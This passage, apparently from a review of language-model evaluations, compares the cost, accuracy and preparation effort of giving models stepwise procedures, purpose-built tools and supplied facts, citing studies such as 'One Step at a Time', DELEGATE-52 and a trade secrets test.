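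Procedures take more work to prepare. *One Step at a Time* reports that wrong tool names, conflicting formats or faulty branches had to be fixed in four domains before the main test. Supplying the steps separately also multiplied the running cost by 2.1 to 2.9, because the model reread the growing conversation at every step, though storing the repeated text could reduce this. Ministral with separate steps still cost about $0.010 per task, less than half of Kimi's $0.021 with the whole procedure, but it was less accurate (67.5% compared with 85.5%).

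Tools vary most in how much effort they take to build. A solver for swapping puzzles takes a few lines of code, but a program that checks textile patterns would have to be written by someone who understands both textiles and programming. General-purpose tools don't always help. Basic file commands lowered scores in DELEGATE-52, whereas using Python to generate Brainfuck code raised scores on Brainfuck tasks.

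Supplied facts, instructions and tools don't fully address failures of judgement. In the trade secrets test, models often misjudged which distinctions mattered, even with every rule and fact in the prompt. A written procedure could tell the model to check each possible argument, but an expert would first have to work out what those checks are. That can take a long time even in an established field, as it did for the maintenance rules behind DiagnosticIQ.
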